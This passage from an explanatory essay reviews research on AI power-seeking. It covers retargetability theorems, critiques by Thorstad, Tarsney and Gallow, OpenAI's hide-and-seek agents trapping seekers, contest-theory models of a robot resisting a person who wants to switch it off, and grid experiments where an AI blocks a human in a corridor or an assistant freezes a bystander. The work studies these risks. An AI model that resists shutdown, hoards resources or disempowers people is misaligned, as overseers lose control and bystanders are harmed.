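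Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that takes in a setting, such as a utility function, and chooses an outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* from the ghost to the fruit if rearranging a setting that leads to the ghost produces one that leads to the fruit. A perfect maximiser is retargetable, and so is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only when the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable.

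In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player can begin by moving down, left, right or up, or by jumping. If the agent chooses the opening move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many rearrangements favour one of the other four moves as favour moving down. The agent doesn't need foresight or a good model of the world for this to hold.

Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained agent. They speculate that more useful training methods will also be more retargetable, since people want to use a general system for many tasks. A method that can produce an agent for almost any task would then produce power-seeking agents under most of its settings.

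This greater generality makes the result less informative about motives. A procedure that ignores its setting and picks an ending at random also counts as retargetable, because two of Pac-Man's three endings involve fruit. It "tends to seek power" only in the sense that the fruit endings outnumber the other one. Counting the cherry and the apple as a single outcome would remove the tendency.

Thorstad lists a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, among the other follow-ups to the original theorem. As its title indicates, it is about trained agents rather than optimal policies. Thorstad expects many of his objections to the original theorem to apply to the follow-ups too.

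### No complete ranking

Tarsney notes that these theorems assume an agent that maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. His own decision trees allow any preferences over final outcomes. Each position in such a tree offers a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about from there.

If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. The agent may still be indifferent, because the extra lottery may be no use to it. But if the position also lets the agent shift a little probability towards any outcome it likes, relative to what the other offers, then every agent with any preference at all chooses it, and would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

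Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power can roughly provide this kind of advantage, though he warns that treating them this way is highly idealised. Survival usually does too, provided the agent could always stay alive, do nothing and get whatever it would have got by dying. But real choices rarely fit either description, because most actions close off some options.

Simply counting options can mislead. In one of his trees, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more options, but an agent with random goals is equally likely to go either way, because both lotteries appeal to the same agents, those that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1. Extra options make a position more popular only when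 they suit agents that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking by power can reliably predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals compares two kinds of control. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome and face an even lottery over the rest. In the other, it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the values come out as follows:

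| | Can rule out one outcome | Can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Which position gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, therefore depends on which kind of agent is choosing. Someone who builds a robot for an errand knows something about how easy it is to please. The coffee robot is easy to please if nearly any way of getting a cup to the desk will do, and hard to please if its owner insists on one particular cup.

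### Who draws the goals

The theorems describe what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values, but Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it actually has. In his example, a man can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If he can also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500, then three quarters of the rearrangements of his values favour a crime. He is still no more likely to commit one, because his values come from his upbringing rather than a random draw, and the new options don't change them.

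Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. Their vote gives every rearrangement equal weight, and they acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking. Turner later replied to Bensinger that "most plans" has no meaning until someone says how likely each plan is. The same applies to "most reward functions".

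Thorstad's objection is convincing against anyone who reads the share of goals as the probability that a trained system will have them, but it doesn't show that training will succeed. He argues that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But a system can learn that something is wrong without caring much about it. How training changes an agent's goals is an empirical question, and the 2019 model doesn't include training.

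He also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, among which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other rooms, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either engineers can remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case it is unclear why the number of states was ever a reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

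A defender could answer that people build agents to do things in the outside world, so counting sheep would satisfy few real goals. That seems right, and it would explain why a coffee robot would stay out of Dreamland. But this explanation depends on the robot's goal, and the symmetry argument was supposed to work without relying on that.

### Options for one agent, losses for another

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers the worry about random goals fair but sets it aside, granting that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favour either. When choices lead to further choices, he finds a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of five days, and each day can take that prize or wait for the next. The first prize has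 only a one-in-five chance of being the one the agent most wants, so the agent will probably wait.

This bias is towards having more possible choices, not towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With up to ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and all but one begin with playing, because only playing can lead to further choices. If the agent is equally likely to settle on any plan, as Gallow supposes, it has a ten-in-eleven chance of pulling the trigger at least once.

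Getting rid of people doesn't necessarily give an agent more choices, either. Gallow points out that other people tend to force decisions on us, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. He also stresses that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. In his own example of an errand, an agent whose goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources or improve its own mind first, because that would delay the milk.

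Thorstad argues that showing an agent would avoid shutdown does not establish that it has a motive for taking over. Resisting shutdown would help an agent that already wants to disempower humanity, but an agent could equally resist shutdown in order to save whales. Predicting catastrophe also requires showing that the agent values its options enough to disempower people for them. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about patient agents and resources would help to show this, but it has not been proved.

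Tarsney's exception for absolute power is the best remaining case for a strong incentive to seek power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be in the best possible position, whatever it wanted. Near-absolute power is almost as good, so most agents would find it tempting unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very serious drawbacks.

An agent with a bounded task often has no reason to seize power if its ordinary plan is likely to work. Suppose the coffee robot has an ordinary plan that works 99% of the time. Even absolute power could add only one percentage point. If a failed attempt to seize power means no coffee, the attempt must succeed more than 99% of the time to be worth making. But an agent whose best ordinary plan for a hard task works only 20% of the time would do better to try to seize power if that gave it a 21% chance of success,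 provided it ignored any other downsides.

Rivals affect both sides of this comparison. Tarsney expects convergence to predict rather little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope to come close to absolute power and attempts to gain more are risky. But a rival who cuts the robot's ordinary chance of success from 99% to 60% makes riskier attempts to gain power worthwhile. The theorems can't settle which effect is larger, because they don't model a rival with goals of its own. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents.

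## Hide-and-seek and other zero-sum contests

In a zero-sum game, every agent faces a rival with goals of its own, unlike the coffee robot and the agent in the maze. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, which is a zero-sum game. The agents ended up trying to control almost every movable object in the arena, and people on both sides of the dispute have cited the result.

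### Forts, ramps and surfing

Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers, in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. At every later step, each hider received 1 if no seeker could see any hider and −1 otherwise, and each seeker received the opposite. The only other scoring rule was a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area, so agents weren't directly rewarded for touching the boxes or ramps.

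The game is zero-sum if we treat each team as one player, and teammates share the same reward. With the discount factor of 0.998 used in training, a reward that arrives just after the preparation phase counts for about 83% of an immediate one, so hiders could benefit from work they did before scoring began.

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which training strengthens whatever behaviour led to more reward. They played against opponents that were learning at the same time, and new strategies appeared in this order:

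| Games played so far | Who changed | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both teams | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build forts from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Move a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp, step onto a loose box and "surf" it to the fort |
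| After that | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building the fort |

Surfing exploits a quirk of the simulation that lets an agent standing on a box grab it and push itself and the box along together. Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy to emerge.

In the final strategy, the hiders lock even the boxes they don't use in the fort, because a seeker can surf in on any box left loose. Locking them all looks like hoarding but was a necessary defence, and the hiders often failed to complete it, so if anything they locked fewer boxes than they needed to. Their reward kept falling even after they had found this defence, which Baker and colleagues attribute to small teams running out of time. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a hider working alone.

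Without seekers, the hiders would collect their full reward at every step without touching a box, because nobody could see them. A robot fetching coffee, by contrast, would still have something to do in an empty building. Hide-and-seek can therefore show that opposition is enough to make agents take control of things, but not that it is necessary.

Opposition worked as a cause only under certain conditions. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, only four of the six stages appeared, and only two did when each side also had just one agent, though the rewards were just as opposed. In some of these one-on-one versions, the hider ran away holding a box as a movable shield. Capability mattered too. Agents that trained on much smaller batches of experience never reached the stage of locking the ramps, and neither did agents whose training ignored anything they couldn't see. A rival gives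 an agent a reason to control an object only if the object can affect the contest, and the agent must also be able to discover that.

### Agents with nobody to beat

Baker and colleagues also trained agents without any competition, but rewarded them for novelty rather than for completing an ordinary task. In one version, an agent received a reward of 0.1/√N for its Nth visit to a state, so the reward was 0.1 for the first visit and 0.01 for the hundredth.

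These agents were rewarded for reaching new states, and how much they moved the boxes depended on what counted as new. When only the boxes' positions counted, a lone agent moved them a great deal. It moved them much less when their rotation and speed also counted, or when everything a hide-and-seek player can observe did. A different novelty reward, based on how badly a network predicts a signal computed from the agent's observations, did slightly better with the full set of observations. OpenAI's summary of the work contrasts the shelters in hide-and-seek with these agents, which moved objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion".

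This comparison is only weak evidence that agents without rivals don't hoard. An agent that seeks novelty has no reason to hoard boxes, since a locked box in a corner soon stops being new. The experiment compares competition with curiosity, not with the ordinary tasks that the dispute is about.

Baker and colleagues also designed five tasks for a single agent, one of which could have been a better test. The agent had to place a box on each of one to four marked sites in a room with eight boxes, so at least four boxes were always spare. Recording what the agent did with the spare boxes would have shown whether an agent with a bounded task and no opponent secures more than it needs, but the published results cover only how quickly and how well the agents learned.

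Those results are weak evidence about whether contests leave agents with a general habit of control. In another task, a lone agent had to build a shelter around a cylinder, much like building a fort. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did no better in the end than agents starting from scratch, and they learned slightly more slowly. Their fort-building skill apparently didn't carry over easily to a setting without seekers. However, the researchers had reset the last layer of each network before these tests, which could have erased such a habit.

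### Two readings of a locked ramp

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cites the game as a simple case of AI systems "discovering" that resources are useful. The boxes and ramps are resources in the sense that what happens to them can greatly affect the reward, so both teams have an incentive to control them. He argues that money, computing power, infrastructure and social influence are resources in the same sense outside the game, and that we should expect a sophisticated agent that plans and understands this to act accordingly.

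Carlsmith cautions that it isn't clear how much planning the hide-and-seek agents did, and that their trainers weren't trying to discourage them from taking things. He also points out that the ramps don't directly help the hiders, who lock them away only because a seeker could use them. He thinks the same incentive could matter in a conflict between humans and AI systems.

Crawford considers the experiment at most weak evidence of a risk from power-seeking. The researchers put agents in an adversarial setting with useful tools available, and the agents learned to use the tools and to keep them from their adversaries. In his view, that doesn't show that an agent sent for coffee would try to acquire all the resources in the world. His main evidence is that the hiders took the ramps only after the seekers had used them, though he acknowledges that a more far-sighted agent might act sooner.

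The order of events supports Crawford less than it seems to. Hiders gained nothing by locking away ramps before seekers could use them, so training did not reinforce it. Agents that learn this way would have waited whether or not controlling the ramps was going to be valuable later. An agent that could work out what a ramp is for might have locked it up in its first game, but it would still have done so because it expected seekers.

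Carlsmith's claim is also more modest than the view Crawford attacks. He says that power-seeking arises from an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances, and that how much power people seek depends on how hard it is to get. Few people would find it worthwhile to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Hide-and-seek supports him on one point, that agents can learn to control whatever affects their reward without anyone telling them to. It can't settle his disagreement with Crawford about how often a capable AI system's circumstances will resemble the game.

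### Guarding the food by trapping the seekers

The most alarming behaviour in the paper comes from a variant in its appendix. Three hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food from two seekers. Every pellet a seeker collected gave each seeker 3 points and took 3 from each hider. The hiders had seven long boxes and 100 time steps in which the seekers couldn't move. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible.

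Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. In another version, where the hiders lost points for going near the walls, they stayed in the middle and used a long box to push the seekers away.

This resembles Omohundro's chess robot and its roboticist, because the hiders disabled whoever threatened their goal. The food was spread over a large area and there were only two seekers, so trapping the seekers took far fewer boxes than enclosing the food. In a zero-sum game, the two methods are equally good for the hiders if both stop the seekers from eating, and the hiders had no other reason to leave the seekers free. But the rules of the game made the seekers opponents, not bystanders.

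Another variant suggests that agents can take only a modest amount when taking more is difficult. Hiders could earn extra points by eating a pellet while hidden, and each time they ate one, a new pellet appeared somewhere in a central square. To eat safely, they needed a fort that enclosed the whole square. When the square's sides were a sixth or a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build one, although the larger of these squares took three times as much training. When its sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. This could be because the larger fort would have taken more effort than the food was worth, or because they never discovered how to build it, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

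### When one player's mistake is another's power

Turner's work on a single agent left open whether gaining POWER takes it away from others. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021), a project Turner mentored, extended the measure to several players and proved a result about constant-sum games.

In his model, chance assigns each player a goal, and everyone knows how likely the different goals are. The players then choose their actions at the same time. To find one player's POWER, hold the strategies of all the others fixed, work out the best the player could do for each goal it might have, and take the average:

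POWER(i, σ) = average over player i's goals of [highest expected reward i can get, given the others' strategies in σ]

Here σ lists every player's strategy, including i's own, although i's own strategy isn't used in the calculation. The theorem applies when the players' rewards always add up to a constant C. The sum of their POWER is then at least C, and equals C exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium.

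A player's best response earns at least as much as its current strategy, so its POWER is at least its actual expected reward. The actual rewards add up to C, so the players' total POWER is at least C. The two totals are equal only if no player could do better by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, total POWER exceeds C by the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best response.

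In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the sides are the same and loses 1 if they differ, so C is 0. Each player has only one possible goal, so there is no need to average over goals.

| How they play | Matcher's POWER | Other player's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both show heads three times in four | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
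| Matcher randomises evenly, other always shows heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both randomise evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both players always show heads, the matcher wins 1 each time. The other player loses 1 but could win 1 by showing tails, so both have a POWER of 1. If both randomise evenly, neither can do better than break even, so both have a POWER of 0. Their total POWER falls from 2 to 0 as their play improves, although their rewards always add up to 0.

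Similarly, in a chess game between two beginners, each could win easily by playing perfectly against the other's mistakes, so both have the power to win, although they can't both win. Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities they have. In the early hide-and-seek games, too, the seekers could have scored more by using the ramps once the hiders had built their first forts, but they took another 75 million games to learn how.

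A reader of the post objected that the result was fairly obvious, because better play in a zero-sum game leaves opponents less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had first expected total POWER to be constant however well people played, and was surprised to learn that it wasn't. The theorem does imply that if two situations have the same constant and everyone plays optimally in both, any POWER one player gains in moving between them is POWER the others lose.

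However, it doesn't follow from the theorem that players will try to gain POWER. In the third row of the table, the matcher has improved its play, but its POWER is still 1 because the measure doesn't depend on its own strategy. The only change is that the other player can no longer exploit it. Neither player has acquired resources, since matching pennies has none. Scarcity of POWER therefore doesn't by itself amount to a fight over resources, though it may well lead to one where controlling an object is the way to stop an opponent from exploiting a mistake, as it was with the ramps.

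Common-payoff games, in which all players have identical rewards, are the other extreme. Poor coordination can reduce total POWER in these games even though the players have no conflict of interest. Stavrianos suspects that total POWER is as high as possible in such games, but this can't be true of every equilibrium. Suppose two robots each earn 1 if both go to the front door, 0.5 if both go to the back door, and 0 if they separate. If each expects the other at the back door, each does best by going there, and their POWER adds up to 1 instead of 2.

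Stavrianos's post treats reward functions as if they specified goals, and Turner later added a warning about this to his own copy of the post. He argues that in training, a reward often works more like a setting for how strongly to adjust the system after each example. The theorem still holds for players who have the goals in the model, but we can't assume that a hider trained with these rewards wants to stay hidden the way a chess player wants to win.

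### Matching a rival

The theorem doesn't show how many resources a contest leads each side to want. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that part of economics studies voluntary trade under well-defined property rights. Contest theory instead studies rivals who spend resources to win a prize.

In a simple contest, an agent spends x units, its rival spends y, and the agent wins with probability x/(x + y). If the prize is worth V and each unit costs c, the agent's expected payoff is

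Vx/(x + y) − cx.

One more unit adds value at the rate Vy/(x + y)², and the agent should stop when that rate has fallen to c. If both sides have the same prize and the same costs, they spend the same amount. Setting y equal to x turns the condition into V/(4x) = c, so each spends

x* = V/(4c).

With a unit cost of 1, each side acquires 25 units when the prize is 100 and 2,500 when it is 10,000. The unopposed agent in the earlier calculation wanted only 4.6 and 9.2 units for the same prizes, because its demand rose with the logarithm of the prize. Demand in the contest is still finite. Each side needs to keep up with its rival, but once both have 25 units in the contest for the prize of 100, an extra unit costs more than it brings.

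The two sides reach this point through what looks like an arms race. An agent's best reply to a rival that spends y is √(Vy/c) − y. For a prize of 100, the best reply to 1 unit is 9, to 9 is 21, and to 21 is about 24.8, after which both sides settle at 25. If the rival spends more than 25, the agent's best reply falls, to 16 against 64 units and to nothing against 100 or more. Opposition can thus raise or lower an agent's demand, depending on the rival's strength. Bostrom's exception for agents with strong rivals fits this pattern.

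The contest is rivalrous but not strictly zero-sum, because the spending is wasted. If each side spends 25 units, each has an even chance of winning, just as if each had spent 1 unit, but together they have used up half the value of the prize. Both would gain from an enforceable agreement to spend less. With more rivals, each spends less but the total waste grows. Ten equal rivals spend 9 units each on a prize of 100, or 90 in total.

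If competing used up nothing of value, the contest would be constant-sum, and each side would take whatever it could reach, as an unopposed agent would. Hide-and-seek is close to this case because locking a box took the hiders only time, and they eventually tried to lock every box.

The two sides can value the prize differently. If a is the agent's prize divided by its unit cost and b is the same ratio for its rival, the agent spends a²b/(a + b)² and wins with probability a/(a + b).

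| Agent's ratio a | Rival's ratio b | Agent spends | Rival spends | Agent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 99.98 | 0.01 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1% |

An agent that cares enormously about winning wants 2,500 units against an equally determined rival, but only 98 against one that cares much less. However high its own ratio, it never wants more units than the rival's ratio, b, because once it has b units, even a first unit would bring the rival no net gain.

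Suppose the rival is a person who wants to switch off the coffee robot, and b is 100 for that person. A robot that weighs one cup of coffee against many other things, with a ratio of 1, barely resists and nearly always loses. A robot that cares only about the coffee has a huge ratio, so it spends almost 100 units and the person gives up.

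## Two agents with unrelated goals on one grid

Most people who share a building with a robot are not its opponents, unlike someone who wants to switch it off. A cleaner and a coffee robot, for example, want different things, and neither gains when the other fails, though each may get in the other's way. So Stavrianos's theorem about constant-sum games doesn't cover this pair. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, hypothesises a general link between how far agents' interests agree and how scarce POWER is, but doesn't prove one for games between the constant-sum and common-payoff extremes.

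Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) simulated two agents with unrelated goals in a series of three posts, which ends with *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*. They found that the agents tend to disagree about which positions are good to be in, which they called "instrumental misalignment-by-default". If the result carries over to ordinary goals, power-seeking could produce conflict even without a zero-sum game.

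### A human who learns first

The simulation has two agents, a "human" and an "AI", on a small grid. At each step, each agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and in the basic version they can stand in the same cell. On a 3×3 grid, each agent has 9 possible positions, which makes 81 joint positions. A goal is a reward function that gives each joint position a random number between 0 and 1.

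The human learns first. For each goal it might have, it finds the best policy while the AI moves at random, as if the AI were part of nature. Harris and Suo then freeze that policy, and the AI learns the best response to it for a goal of its own. This order reflects their assumption that a powerful AI will learn so much faster than people that people will seem to stand still. It also avoids the multiple Nash equilibria that could arise if both agents adapted to each other, in which case each agent's POWER would depend on which equilibrium they reached.

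Because of this order, POWER means something slightly different for each agent. The AI's POWER is the best it can do from a given position, averaged over its possible goals, much as in Turner's single-agent measure. The human's POWER is how well its old policies work now that the AI has learned to respond to them. A human who adapted to the AI might do better, so some of the human's losses may come from freezing its policies.

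Harris and Suo compare two correlations. The reward correlation measures how similar the agents' goals are. It is 1 if their rewards always match in every joint position, and 0 if their rewards are independent. The POWER correlation measures whether the same positions are good for both agents. It is the correlation between the two agents' POWER values across all joint positions. A negative value means positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

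### From identical goals to unrelated ones

When the two agents have identical goals, they are in a common-payoff game, and their POWER correlation is exactly 1 because they always receive the same reward. The human's POWER is higher when the AI has more options. It is 0.921 when the AI stands in the centre and the human in a corner, and 0.914 when they swap places. Harris and Suo say that the human trusts the AI to look after its interests. A simpler explanation is that only the AI in this pair has learned how to play, so it can use the extra options better than the human can.

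Agents with identical rewards have no motive to weaken each other, but Li and Dennis argue in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that training agents only on a shared task reward can still concentrate power in one of them. If that agent fails or turns hostile, everyone's reward can collapse. The concentration is a by-product of learning the task efficiently and doesn't require a conflict of interest.

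With unrelated goals, the POWER correlation on the 3×3 grid falls to about −0.5. The human's POWER is now highest when the human is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. The AI's POWER is also highest when the AI is in the centre, but the human's position hardly affects it.

To find out how similar the goals must be to prevent this, Harris and Suo mixed the two cases, giving the agents identical goals with some probability and unrelated goals otherwise. The POWER correlation reaches zero at a reward correlation of about 0.2, which means that the agents receive identical goals in about one draw out of five. In the other draws, the conflict is as strong as before. The result therefore describes a designer with a one-in-five chance of giving the agents identical goals. It doesn't measure how much partial overlap would be enough, because no single pair has partly overlapping goals. Harris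 and Suo point out that a different way of mixing would give a different curve.

They also warn against using correlation to judge whether a real system's goals are safe. Suppose a person scores 100 outcomes from 1 to 100, and an AI gives them the same scores, except that it gives 101 to the person's worst outcome. The correlation between their scores is 0.94, but the AI would pick the outcome the person likes least if it were free to choose.

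An average over positions can hide conflicts too. In an example from Harris and Suo, two friends playing Minecraft, a game about mining and building, benefit from building things together. Most positions that are good for one may be good for the other, but if one mines a block of gold, the other can't have it.

### A maze with a dead end

The larger experiments all use a 31-cell maze and agents with unrelated goals. Short-sighted agents have a discount factor of 0.1, and far-sighted agents have one of 0.99. In half of the runs the agents can pass through each other, and in the other half they can't occupy the same cell, so one can block the other.

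| Agents | POWER correlation when they can overlap | POWER correlation when they can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

In the first post of the series, which looks at one agent at a time, Harris found that a longer planning horizon concentrates POWER in fewer, more central cells. He tentatively suggested that far-sighted agents might therefore compete for those cells. In the maze, however, far-sighted agents are less at odds than short-sighted ones when the agents can overlap, perhaps because both can stand in the best cell at once. A valuable position causes conflict only if one agent's use of it leaves the other worse off.

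Blocking makes short-sighted agents slightly less opposed because it gives them a shared reason to keep their distance. Two agents next to each other restrict each other's moves, so both have less POWER there than they would farther apart.

For far-sighted agents, blocking has the opposite effect. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an AI at the mouth of the corridor can keep the human inside. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in the corridor and the AI is near enough to block the exit. The human's POWER is much lower in those cells. Signs of this option appeared rather suddenly as Harris and Suo raised the discount factor above about 0.9, which surprised them.

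This is the most worrying result in the series, because the AI gains from being able to trap a human who has done nothing to oppose it. But the AI wouldn't necessarily use that ability, since keeping the human in means standing at the mouth of the corridor, where it has fewer options of its own. In a reply to a reader, Harris wrote that the AI in this example values being able to restrict the human's options, but would rather keep its own options than do so. The experiment measures the value of positions, averaged over many goals, and not how often an AI actually closes the corridor.

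### Caring where the other agent stands

The agents' goals are statistically unrelated, but each goal depends on both agents' positions. Each joint position has its own reward, so when the AI takes a step, every cell the human could move to changes in value for them. Harris and Suo acknowledge in a footnote that their agents interact this way even when they can pass through each other. It is as if the cleaner's satisfaction with standing by the window changed completely whenever the coffee robot moved.

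In a simplified version, only the next step counts and the human has four possible moves. The human doesn't know which move the AI will make, so it picks the move with the best average reward over all the AI's possible moves. The AI knows the human's frozen policy, so it can pick the best joint position.

| AI's possible moves | Human's average reward | AI's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
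| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

As the AI gains options, its reward rises and the human's falls. The human does worse because the AI has become harder to predict, and an AI that moved at random would lower the human's reward by exactly as much. The human still has four moves, and the AI has taken nothing from it.

These figures are close to what the full simulation gives for short-sighted agents. In one pair of positions where the agents can overlap, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in a corridor with three possible moves and 0.653 when the AI is at a junction with four. Across all 81 joint positions on the 3×3 grid, the one-step version gives a POWER correlation of about −0.6, close to the −0.5 that Harris and Suo found. Much of the "misalignment" between short-sighted agents can therefore arise without any hoarding or obstruction.

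The order of learning also matters in this version. If the AI announced its move first and the human then chose, the human would get 0.80 however many moves the AI had. But the AI could no longer predict the human, and with four moves each its own reward would fall to 0.65, so the agents would have swapped positions. They therefore compete over who gets to respond to the other, and freezing the human's policy gives the AI that advantage.

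Now suppose that each agent cares only about which cell it is in, and that both can occupy the same cell. Neither agent's position then matters to the other. Since every combination of positions counts once, the POWER correlation is exactly zero. The agents' goals are as unrelated as before, but the conflict is gone, so unrelated goals alone can't produce it.

Most errands are probably closer to this second case. A coffee robot needs the cup to reach the desk, and the cleaner's position matters only if the cleaner is in the doorway. If the two can block each other, they can still conflict, but only where their routes cross or where both need the same thing, such as a charger. A robot that cared only about its own position would also gain little from trapping someone in a corridor, because it couldn't use the clear path everywhere else while it stood guard.

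But some ordinary jobs depend on many shared facts. Scheduling an office's meetings depends on where almost everyone is, and so does directing traffic. The grid is a better model of those jobs than of fetching coffee. The number of facts that a goal and other agents' goals both depend on may therefore predict conflict better than whether the goals are related.

Harris and Suo suggest testing other kinds of goals, because real-world rewards are sparser than theirs and often include a few very large ones. They describe their findings as existence proofs based on examples, and say it would be good news if the misalignment turned out to be less robust than they think. In early tests, the results depended fairly strongly on how the AI moved while the human was learning.

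A correlation of −0.54 indicates that the agents' interests in positions usually diverge, but not by how much. When the AI moves from the corridor to the junction, the human's POWER falls by only 4%, so keeping the AI out of the junction would have to take very little effort to be worthwhile. Harris calls the results direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, and in Thorstad's terms they do support a form of Goal Realization. They don't establish Goal Pursuit, because an agent can benefit from a position without benefiting enough to fight for it.

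### An assistant and a bystander

A later experiment observes an agent's behavior when the goals are more like errands. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) places a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each score 1 for reaching a goal cell, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. Only the assistant learns, and its training reward takes no account of how the bystander fares.

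Yang and colleagues measure the bystander's influence by how much its actions affect the state of the grid three steps later. They say the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. The assistant's objective is either to increase the user's influence, measured the same way, or to infer where the user is going and help it get there. Each row of the table covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

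| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment: assistant increases the user's influence | Layouts with disempowerment: assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss of influence, however small, so the figures near 50% are hard to interpret. An assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander would also reduce its influence some of the time. The 96% figure does not have this problem. In the layouts where the bystander lost most, the assistant froze it whenever it tried to move near the user.

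Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant working towards an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removes. When the assistant instead aims to increase the user's influence, it is trained on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, so it has less reason to intervene. The ability to freeze someone thus led to very different results under two objectives that both sound helpful. Greater ability didn't always harm the bystander more. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user, and when its objective was the user's influence, it disempowered the bystander less often than one that could only move nearby boxes.

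Some of the losses involved no interference. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner, shut in by a box, and the assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to reach that corner. Elsewhere, an assistant that could only push boxes stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run.

This is better evidence about behavior than the maze, and it counts against the view that only an opponent gives an agent reason to control others, because the bystander wasn't competing with the user for points. But the researchers had given the assistant the ability to freeze people, so it was using power it already had, and they did not test how far it would go to get more. The assistant also lost nothing under its objective by freezing the bystander, just as a coffee robot loses nothing by adding safeguards when the burden falls on someone else. As in the work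 of Harris and Suo, the bystander couldn't learn to respond.

In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, an assistant trained on the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence raised the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user scored significantly less with this assistant, apparently because some of what the original assistant did to the bystander had been useful to the user. A designer who wants to protect bystanders may therefore have to accept an assistant that helps its user somewhat less.

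### Pizza for people who defer

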